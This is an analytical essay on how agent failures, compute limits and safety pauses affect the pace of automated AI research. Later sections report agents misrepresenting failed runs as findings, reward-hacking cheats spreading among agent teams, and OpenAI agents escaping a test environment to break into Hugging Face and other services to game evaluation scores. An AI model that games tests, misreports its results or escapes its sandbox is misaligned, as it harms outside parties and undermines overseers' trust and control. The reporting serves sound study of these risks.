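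When runs are cheap, people's time becomes the main expense. At $1 a run, all 1,520 runs cost $1,520. If a researcher paid $150 an hour spends two hours checking each of the 65 ideas that passed, the checking costs $19,500. A better first test would then help far more than cheaper runs. If only 1% of bad ideas passed it instead of 5%, the researcher would have 26 ideas to check instead of 65.

Even an expensive failure slows research only if the money would have achieved more elsewhere. Suppose 10% of human researchers' ideas are good, compared with 2% of the agents', but each human idea costs $10,000 in researchers' time, while the agents' ideas cost almost nothing. Both groups' ideas go through the same test, with eight repeat runs.

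| | Agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tried for each true success | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Runs for each true success | 95 | 25 |
| Cost of a true success at $1,000 a run | $95,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of a true success at $1 million a run | $95 million | $25 million |

The agents are the better choice when a run costs less than about $1,800. Above that, the researchers' better judgment outweighs the low cost of the agents' ideas. So a company could sensibly give agents most of its small experiments and have people decide what to try on its largest clusters.

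### Failure inside the feedback loop

Failure can also affect how the pace of progress changes over time. In the standard model of the feedback loop, each doubling of AI software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, where *r* is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles once.

Suppose half of the agents' work is useless and this share never changes. Every doubling then takes twice as long. If *r* is 1.2, doublings that would have taken 30, 27 and 24 days take 60, 53 and 48 days, so progress still accelerates. In this model, a constant failure rate slows progress but doesn't change whether it accelerates.

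A rising failure rate can change the direction. Suppose the remaining problems get harder for agents, so that with each doubling of software their success rate falls to 2^(−*k*) times what it was. From one doubling to the next:

1. The amount of successful research needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. The number of AI researchers doubles.
3. Each of them produces only 2^(−*k*) times as many usable results.

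Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / (2 × 2^(−*k*)) = 2^(1/*r* + *k* − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only while 1/*r* + *k* is below 1.

With an *r* of 1.2, *k* has to stay below about 0.17 for progress to keep accelerating. A fall in the success rate of about 11% per doubling, such as from 50% to about 44.5%, is enough to stop the acceleration. If the success rate fell by 20% per doubling, successive doublings would take 30, 33 and 37 days. With a higher *r*, the success rate can fall faster before acceleration stops, by up to 18% per doubling at an *r* of 1.4 and 29% at an *r* of 2.

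A rising success rate can speed research up. If *r* is 0.9, progress would normally slow down, but it would accelerate if the success rate rose by more than 8% per doubling. The acceleration could not last, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. A rate that starts at 50% and rises by 8% per doubling reaches that limit after nine doublings.

These thresholds only illustrate how sensitive the loop is, and it would be easy to count the same failures twice. Economists and AI researchers estimated *r* from fields in which people did the research, so the estimates already include any rise in failures as good ideas became rarer. *k* should therefore cover only the additional decline from using agents, such as a success rate that drops faster than people's would on the same problems.

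### Success rates at OpenAI

In the best public data on real research work, agents' success rates have been rising. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

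OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the overall success rate is 45%. If researchers learn to keep the hard tasks for themselves, the rate rises to 70% although the agents are no better. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder work, which would hide part of an improvement. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, but this doesn't show how the difficulty changed among tasks of the same length.

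The way OpenAI judges success also adds uncertainty. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out the tasks whose outcome was unclear. If those were mostly failures, the true success rates were lower than reported. The November comparison uses an updated method.

Agents' success depends at least as much on the type of work as on its length. From August to mid-October, their success rate without help ranged from 79% for checks on training runs to 25% for inference code.

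Whether a 25% success rate is useful depends on how long checking takes. If a researcher checks each result and redoes the failures from scratch, the agent saves time only if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the researcher would need to do the task. For a three-hour task and a 25% success rate, checking must take less than 45 minutes. The rise from 23% to 46% doubled this limit from 41 to 83 minutes.

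Researchers can sometimes correct an agent partway through a task instead of starting again after a failure. They did so at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data. A failed solo attempt therefore sets the work back less, but many of the successes needed some of a person's attention.

OpenAI's staff seem to think the agents are worth using despite their failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at the company. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, and some interviewees complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. But people who lost more time to failures than they gained from successes would be unlikely to make that trade.

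The agents' work also has to be worth what it costs. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would pay for 16 hours of human work at $150 an hour. To break even, that researcher's agents would need to do about two days of useful human work every day. The real threshold is probably lower, because OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices and its researchers probably earn more than $150 an hour.

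### Why long tasks fail more often

Open-ended research takes weeks or months, much longer than the tasks in OpenAI's data. Success rates on projects that long depend on how quickly errors build up.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule based on METR's tests of agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. The idea is that a task consists of many steps, that the agent must get all of them right, and that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same for every minute of work. (The minutes are those a person would need.) Success then declines like a radioactive material with a half-life:

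success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To succeed 80% of the time, the agent needs tasks no longer than about a third of its time horizon, and for 99% the limit is about a seventieth.

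Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption that the risk is constant. Gus Hamilton had reanalyzed METR's data with a formula that lets the risk change during a task, and for every model the risk seemed to fall as the task went on. In Hamilton's formula, the exponent is −(*t*/*h*)^*c*, where *c* is about 0.6 for AI agents. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would then succeed on about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under the half-life rule.

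OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of both versions, because its second group of tasks is twice as long as its first:

| | Actual success, 2–4 hours | Half-life prediction, 4–8 hours | Prediction with *c* = 0.6 | Actual success, 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 31% | 35% |

The half-life rule is far too pessimistic, but Hamilton's version comes close in both months. Researchers may have delegated only the long tasks that suited agents especially well, which would make the decline look gentler than it is.

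A lower *c* improves an agent's odds on long tasks but worsens them on short ones. With *c* at 0.6, an agent reaches 80% reliability only on tasks about a seventh as long as its time horizon, instead of a third. The estimates for 99% reliability are hardly usable. Ord notes that Hamilton's formula gives a task length one-twentieth of what METR's formula gives, and that the data are not enough to tell which is right.

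The data also can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks with 80% probability and at the other half with 20% probability, for an average of 50%. If the risk per hour stays constant within each kind of task, its chances of success on two-hour versions are 64% and 4%, for an average of 34%. That is almost exactly what Hamilton's formula predicts, even though the risk never fell during any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that when success declines this slowly with task length, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

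Zhao also found that the same steps can get harder when they belong to a longer task. An open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the result of the one before. The model got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to 48 steps. The result was similar in all four of Zhao's experiments, one of which used a different model. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

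Both models are small and the work was arithmetic, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in research. But the finding is a reason not to predict how agents will do on a month-long project from how they do on its parts.

Reliable checks along the way can largely prevent errors from building up. An agent that gets each of eight steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task only 43% of the time. If each step is checked and the agent can retry once after a mistake, the figure rises to 92%, with about 10% more work for the agent. Software tests can often provide these checks for code, but checking whether a research direction is still promising is much harder.

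### Work that is almost good enough

Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work shows why partial success can still leave people with a lot to do. In October, the work of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of Epoch AI's requirements. But Hong and colleagues say that their work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. None of the six models that Hong tested in November reached the employee standard either.

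The remaining 35% may also be the harder part. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the tested models' answers so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

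A crashed program wastes one run, but this kind of failure looks like a result, so further experiments may build on its wrong conclusion. A reviewer would have had to check the setup as well as the write-up to catch the mistake, which takes longer. The agents that exaggerated their results in InnovationEval created the same problem.

Once a model passes the standard, the savings can come quickly. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The organization now partly automates that work.

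### When cheating spreads

In the example with 1,000 ideas, repeat runs removed the false positives because those ideas had passed by luck. Repeat runs don't remove reward hacking, because a trick that fools the test once will usually fool it again. If 24 of the 49 false positives came from tricks, those 24 would pass the repeat runs too, and the company would adopt 16 real improvements and 24 fake ones.

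Tricks can also spread when agents read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the faulty test.

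When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labeled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Catching the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was almost always marked as rejected. A reviewer that caught cheats at this rate would keep nearly all the fake improvements out of a company's models, but the company would still pay for the wasted attempts and the reviews.

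Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning in the team's chat and to 2 with two warnings. A warning did much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So cheating does not inevitably spread when agents work in teams.

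Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass. Real research projects may rarely create these conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem within the same conversation, but in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

### How often people fail

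Human researchers also fail often, which makes the agents' failure rates look less unusual. The inventor of paired head attention and Karpathy's autoresearch agent each succeeded about 3% of the time. But their successes were very different. The inventor's one successful idea sped up an already highly tuned program by about 3%, while the agent needed 20 changes to gain 11% on a less polished one.

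Skilled people also failed many of METR's tasks. In the data that Ord used in 2025, they succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. Their success rate fell more slowly than the agents' as tasks got longer, and it was still above 20% on 12-hour tasks, where the half-life rule would predict about 6%. People may be better at noticing and fixing their earlier mistakes. But the data combine people of different ability, which by itself would make the decline look slower.

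Hamilton's estimate of *c* for people is 0.37, compared with about 0.6 for agents. With these values, if a person and an agent both succeeded on half of all one-day tasks, the person would have a 31% chance on a four-day task and the agent 20%. On a 30-day task, the person would have a 9% chance and the agent about 0.5%, so equal time horizons would not make agents as good as people at long projects.

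Success rates also count all successes equally, although a few ideas account for much of the progress in AI. In The Rundown AI's account, the OpenAI researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's agent software, had helped produce key insights for pretraining, the main stage of training. One insight that improves a leading model can make up for a very large number of failed attempts.

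## Do experiments, rather than ideas, set the pace?

An idea improves a model only after someone has tested it, and testing takes chips and time. If AI supplies ideas and code almost instantly but each training run takes as long as before, the training runs will limit how fast research can go.

Under Amdahl's law, the work that agents can't speed up limits how much faster research can go. If agents do 90% of the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes about 9 times faster, but if they do only half of it a hundred times faster, research goes about twice as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of the work is waiting for experiments.

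Companies have already run into slow steps. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and people could no longer review code as fast as it arrived. Employees also came up with far more projects than the company could pursue. Software can help with code review. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

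A shortage of chips is harder to fix with software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. Experiments were also the main cost for the agents in METR's speedrun test.

### Can thinking replace compute?

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of slow work is fixed. But researchers who think longer may plan better and need fewer experiments. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

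research effort = [γ · *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

*K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is the thinking that people and AI do, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. An elasticity of 0 means the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers.

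When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the part of the formula that contains *L* shrinks toward zero as a company adds AI researchers. That leaves only the compute part, so research effort can never rise above γ^(σ/(σ − 1)) · *K*.

When σ and γ are both 0.5 and *K* is 1, the formula becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/*L*), which is Amdahl's law for speeding up half the work by a factor of *L*. The table shows how many times faster research would go with more thinking but no more compute, with equal weight on each.

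| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply upper limits of about 2 to 100.

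The table doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. If each improvement takes more experiments than the last, a company with a fixed number of chips will slow down again after it gets close to the limit.

Even an elasticity of exactly 1, which sets no upper limit, makes runaway progress much less likely. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%. This weighting cuts their estimates of the returns to research to a third of what they would otherwise be.

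### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies. Their data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They compared the price of compute with wages and looked at how much compute each company used per employee.

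Measuring compute directly gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means thinking could easily replace compute. Counting experiments close in size to a company's largest training run instead gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically no different from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because large experiments became more expensive while compute became cheaper. The price of a given amount of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending, as we would expect if compute and staff can easily replace each other. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments,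 which suggests that they could not replace them with more staff.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. The later estimate of 90% for experiments would make it nine times the training compute. The error would affect their results only if the true ratio changed over time, and they warn that this could make the result for large experiments badly wrong.

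The higher estimate is not robust either. Using only data from 2020 onward lowered it to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89. The 0.89 estimate is below the threshold of 1, but it is too imprecise to rule out 1.

In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

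### Ideas that work only at scale

Whether thinking can replace compute depends largely on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, but its compute would keep growing at the usual rate.

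Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main obstacle. One said that experiments were already queued for chips. Others noted that some methods work only on large models. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that tried it only on the smaller models might have abandoned it.

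The researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster in this scenario. In the formula with equal weights, those guesses correspond to elasticities between 0.5 and about 0.93, all below the threshold of 1. But they came from five people in the interviewers' own professional networks, who stressed how uncertain their guesses were.

Past progress also seems to have depended partly on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that better methods made the main stage of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones.

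Such gains would be hard to repeat on a fixed number of chips, but researchers may have found these methods because they were looking for them. Companies kept building larger clusters, so they had good reason to want methods that suited larger models. With fixed compute, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

### Getting more from each experiment

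Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that more efficient software doesn't allow more of these because companies also use it to improve the largest models.

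The note has a good reply to this. Algorithmic progress did not slow down over the previous ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. The number of possible experiments fell because those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. But companies also hired many more researchers in those years, which may have made up for some of the lost experiments.

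The note also questions whether estimates from manufacturing apply to AI. Those estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed about twofold, whereas AI could multiply the amount of thinking by thousands. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The note estimates that the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In the table, using 0.83 instead of 1 makes little difference at 10 times the thinking but a large difference at 1,000 times, so compute would mainly limit the later stages of an explosion.

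The interviewed researchers disagreed about how much it would help to plan experiments better. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve. Another suggested that a few experiments provide most of the value, so an AI that chose well could run more of those. The researchers expected less from removing coding errors in the largest runs, because teams usually find those errors at a smaller scale. Avoiding experiments designed to answer the wrong question could save much more.

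*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute good planning can save. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same in every run, did the coding. Each run had 40 hours on one H100 chip. The eight tasks covered work such as choosing training data and adapting existing models. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the model was judged against the best human attempt.

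If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Extra thinking may save compute even within one model. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. It often predicted results and decided what would make it stop an experiment early. The gain is small enough to be due to chance, but Opus 5.0 also did better at each higher reasoning-length setting.

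This is the most direct evidence so far that thinking can replace compute. It also shows that some of the judgment that agents lacked in open-ended research is improving quickly, at least when someone else has chosen the problem and the scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54.

The models have improved more at reaching a given result quickly than at reaching a better one. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model compare 540 submissions with the literature, and it found no new component in any of them.

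The tasks were small and quick to score. The results show that AI can get more out of small experiments, but not that small experiments can replace large ones.

### Experiments that have to wait for one another

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but some experiments depend on the results of others. Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with two weeks of thinking followed by two weeks of training. The project would take 40 weeks, and agents that think instantly would cut this to 20. A thousand times as many agents and chips could test more ideas in each round, and perhaps make some rounds unnecessary, but every remaining round would still need two weeks of training.

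Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard models of the feedback loop mistakenly allow enough researchers to make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that hires more and more engineers. No number of them could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would still have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

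Coordination is another limit, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they learn. Copies of one model also tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time improvement in teamwork.

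What happens after that depends on how quickly researchers get better at dividing up the work, for example through faster chips or software that coordinates agents. If their ability to do this improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard model still holds. If it improves more slowly, an explosion could take longer to develop, and if it improves more slowly still, automation might raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

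Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion. But hardly anyone has studied how much research can run in parallel. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same fixed time on the NanoGPT speedrun and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### Problems with a pattern to learn

A clever researcher can skip most of the experiments on some problems but not others. In the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham compares innovation to searching a hidden landscape. If every point is independent of the others, intelligence hardly helps, because the searcher only has to remember which points they have tried. If the landscape has a deeper pattern, a good reasoner can use a few results to predict distant ones.

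For example, suppose one idea in 50 works. If nothing distinguishes the good ideas before testing, finding one takes 50 tests on average, whether a person or an AI picks them. If an AI can tell that all the good ideas are in a certain fifth of the candidates, finding one takes ten tests on average.

Cunningham expects AI to help greatly with predicting how proteins fold, because folding follows patterns a model can learn. It should help much less with discovering new species, because nobody can work out from first principles what lives in an unexplored place. It should also do little for breeders who simply replant the best of each crop, because the size and speed of the harvests limit their progress.

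The results of AI experiments are at least partly predictable. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that each score will equal the last and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by around October 2030. A model that can confidently predict a result does not need to run the experiment, though these were again small experiments on problems with a clear score.

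### Experiments in the physical world

Experiments in biology, medicine and materials science are harder to speed up. Cells and crops need time to grow, repeating an experiment can use up costly materials, and trials on people need approval. One researcher in Forethought's interviews said that the supply of real-world data severely limits robotics, and that even AI for protein folding or fusion reactors needs such data to confirm its results.

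The development of the drug rentosertib shows which steps AI speeds up and which it does not. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and to design a molecule that acts on that target. It reported that this work, which often takes several years, produced a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months.

AI brought no comparable saving in the tests that followed. Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021, and the results of a mid-stage trial appeared in Nature Medicine more than four years later, in June 2025. In the trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Better software cannot shorten those 12 weeks, and a drug usually has to go through larger trials before it can be sold.

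Amdahl's law also applies to drug development. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and the first four go into finding the molecule, making that stage instant would still leave eight years. AI could save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since each failure can waste years of trials. But as Anthropic points out, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

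The researcher who brought up the shortage of real-world data thought AI might contribute most by designing laboratories that give faster feedback. Until such laboratories exist, progress in these sciences could lag far behind progress in AI.

### Which limits apply to AI research

AI research avoids most of these delays. Its experiments run on computers and are easy to repeat, and many take only minutes. It depends on the physical world mainly for chips, data centers and electricity, which take a long time to build and connect.

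Compute is the limit most likely to matter as agents improve. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran more of them on average than at any time since the company began tracking this in January 2025. But its compute had also grown significantly, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from agents.

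Agents also run on chips, which are then unavailable for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI apparently decided that more work by agents was a good use of chips, which would make little sense if experiments were already the only limit. However, the share may have started out tiny, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large it is now.

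For now, human review and the choice of projects also slow research, as Anthropic's experience shows. Better agents could take over much of that work. They would still have to wait for a large training run to finish, although they might shorten the run or find a way to do without it.

Even with an elasticity of 0.5, the strictest case in the table, abundant AI researchers would double the pace of research. That upper limit also rises in proportion to compute, which companies are still adding. So a shortage of experiments is a much stronger objection to forecasts of runaway progress on a fixed number of chips than to the moderate speedups AI companies now report.

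## Have harmful mistakes by AI agents slowed AI research?

Even a company with plenty of chips will do research more slowly if it is unwilling to run them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training after their agents broke into other organizations' computers. The pauses delayed work on the most advanced models, but much other research continued.

### Why one mistake can cost more than many failed experiments

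A failed experiment wastes time and computing power, but an agent that breaks into someone else's computers also harms people who never agreed to take part. The company running the agent then has to find out what happened, tell the victims and check whether other agents did the same. Customers may leave and governments may sue. Managers may also stop all similar work until they have better safeguards, which delays sound experiments too.

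Just checking for harmful mistakes can be a huge job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of its models' actions), had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no others as serious.

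That is one serious incident for every 120 million transcripts. The true rate may be higher, since an earlier search missed one of the four. Agents that almost never do serious harm can still halt part of a company's work. We can therefore learn little about this kind of disruption from rising success rates on research tasks, such as those OpenAI reported between March and October.

More agents also mean more chances for an accident. A company that runs ten times as many agents has to make each one ten times less likely to cause an accident to keep the number of accidents the same.

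### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Redwood Research, another outside group, also concluded that the agents were seeking a better score and had no longer-term scheme (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The attack was thus closely related to reward hacking, but this time it harmed outsiders.

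Agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On July 20, after discovering this, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provided containers (separate environments in which programs run) for training. The company brought the service back with much tighter restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their work to fit them. Meanwhile, OpenAI used far less compute for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, often while running code or using other tools.

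OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total for either.

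A separate restriction began on August 7, when OpenAI found early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company's safety rules, first published in 2023, required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The August figures therefore reflect the effects of both this precaution and the July mistake.

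### Where the compute went

In the week after August 7, the compute allocated to Astra fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed. The compute allocated to other models, which had much more to begin with, rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

OpenAI did not publish the underlying amounts, but we can work out their proportions. The other models gained 0.85 × 59.2%, or about 50%, of Astra's original compute. If that gain was 17.2% of what they already had, they started with about 2.9 times as much compute as Astra. The table sets the original total at 100.

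| | Before August 7 | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Astra's share of compute fell from about a quarter to a ninth, while total compute fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the compute "moved rather than stopped."

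How much research OpenAI lost depends on what the 12.8 diverted units achieved. Assuming every unit of compute was equally valuable before the restriction, the loss was about 2% if the diverted units kept their full value, about 9% if they kept half, and about 15% if they achieved nothing. The loss would be larger if work on Astra had been worth more than other work, as seems plausible for a company's most advanced model. If each unit spent on Astra was worth twice as much as one spent elsewhere, moving the compute reduced the total value of research by about 14%, even though the chips stayed in use.

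OpenAI has not said how valuable the diverted work was. It reports only that the pattern is "consistent with substitution" and that researchers said they found other uses for compute they could no longer spend on Astra. Some of the increase for other models might have happened anyway.

The 59.2% fall also had an unusual starting point. Astra's compute had already dropped after July 20, and from then until August 6, most of the compute in its reinforcement learning experiments went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. The August restriction may therefore have displaced a good deal of safety testing as well as work on making the model more capable.

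The July shutdown seems to have been harder to work around. Researchers can switch to another model when one is restricted, but many teams depended on the service that OpenAI shut down. The company reports no comparable offset for that period, only the sharp fall in reinforcement learning compute. Restricting one model may therefore slow a company much less than restricting the tools all its models use.

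### More pauses at both companies

Anthropic began checking its own records after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. On July 23 it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet during evaluations, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It also paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also describes two earlier interruptions.

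OpenAI paused training again on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Four weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training with internet access barred, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026).

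| Period in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or undid | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Part of a reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the environments used for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
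| July–August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| September–October | OpenAI | Training of the latest models | Up to four weeks |

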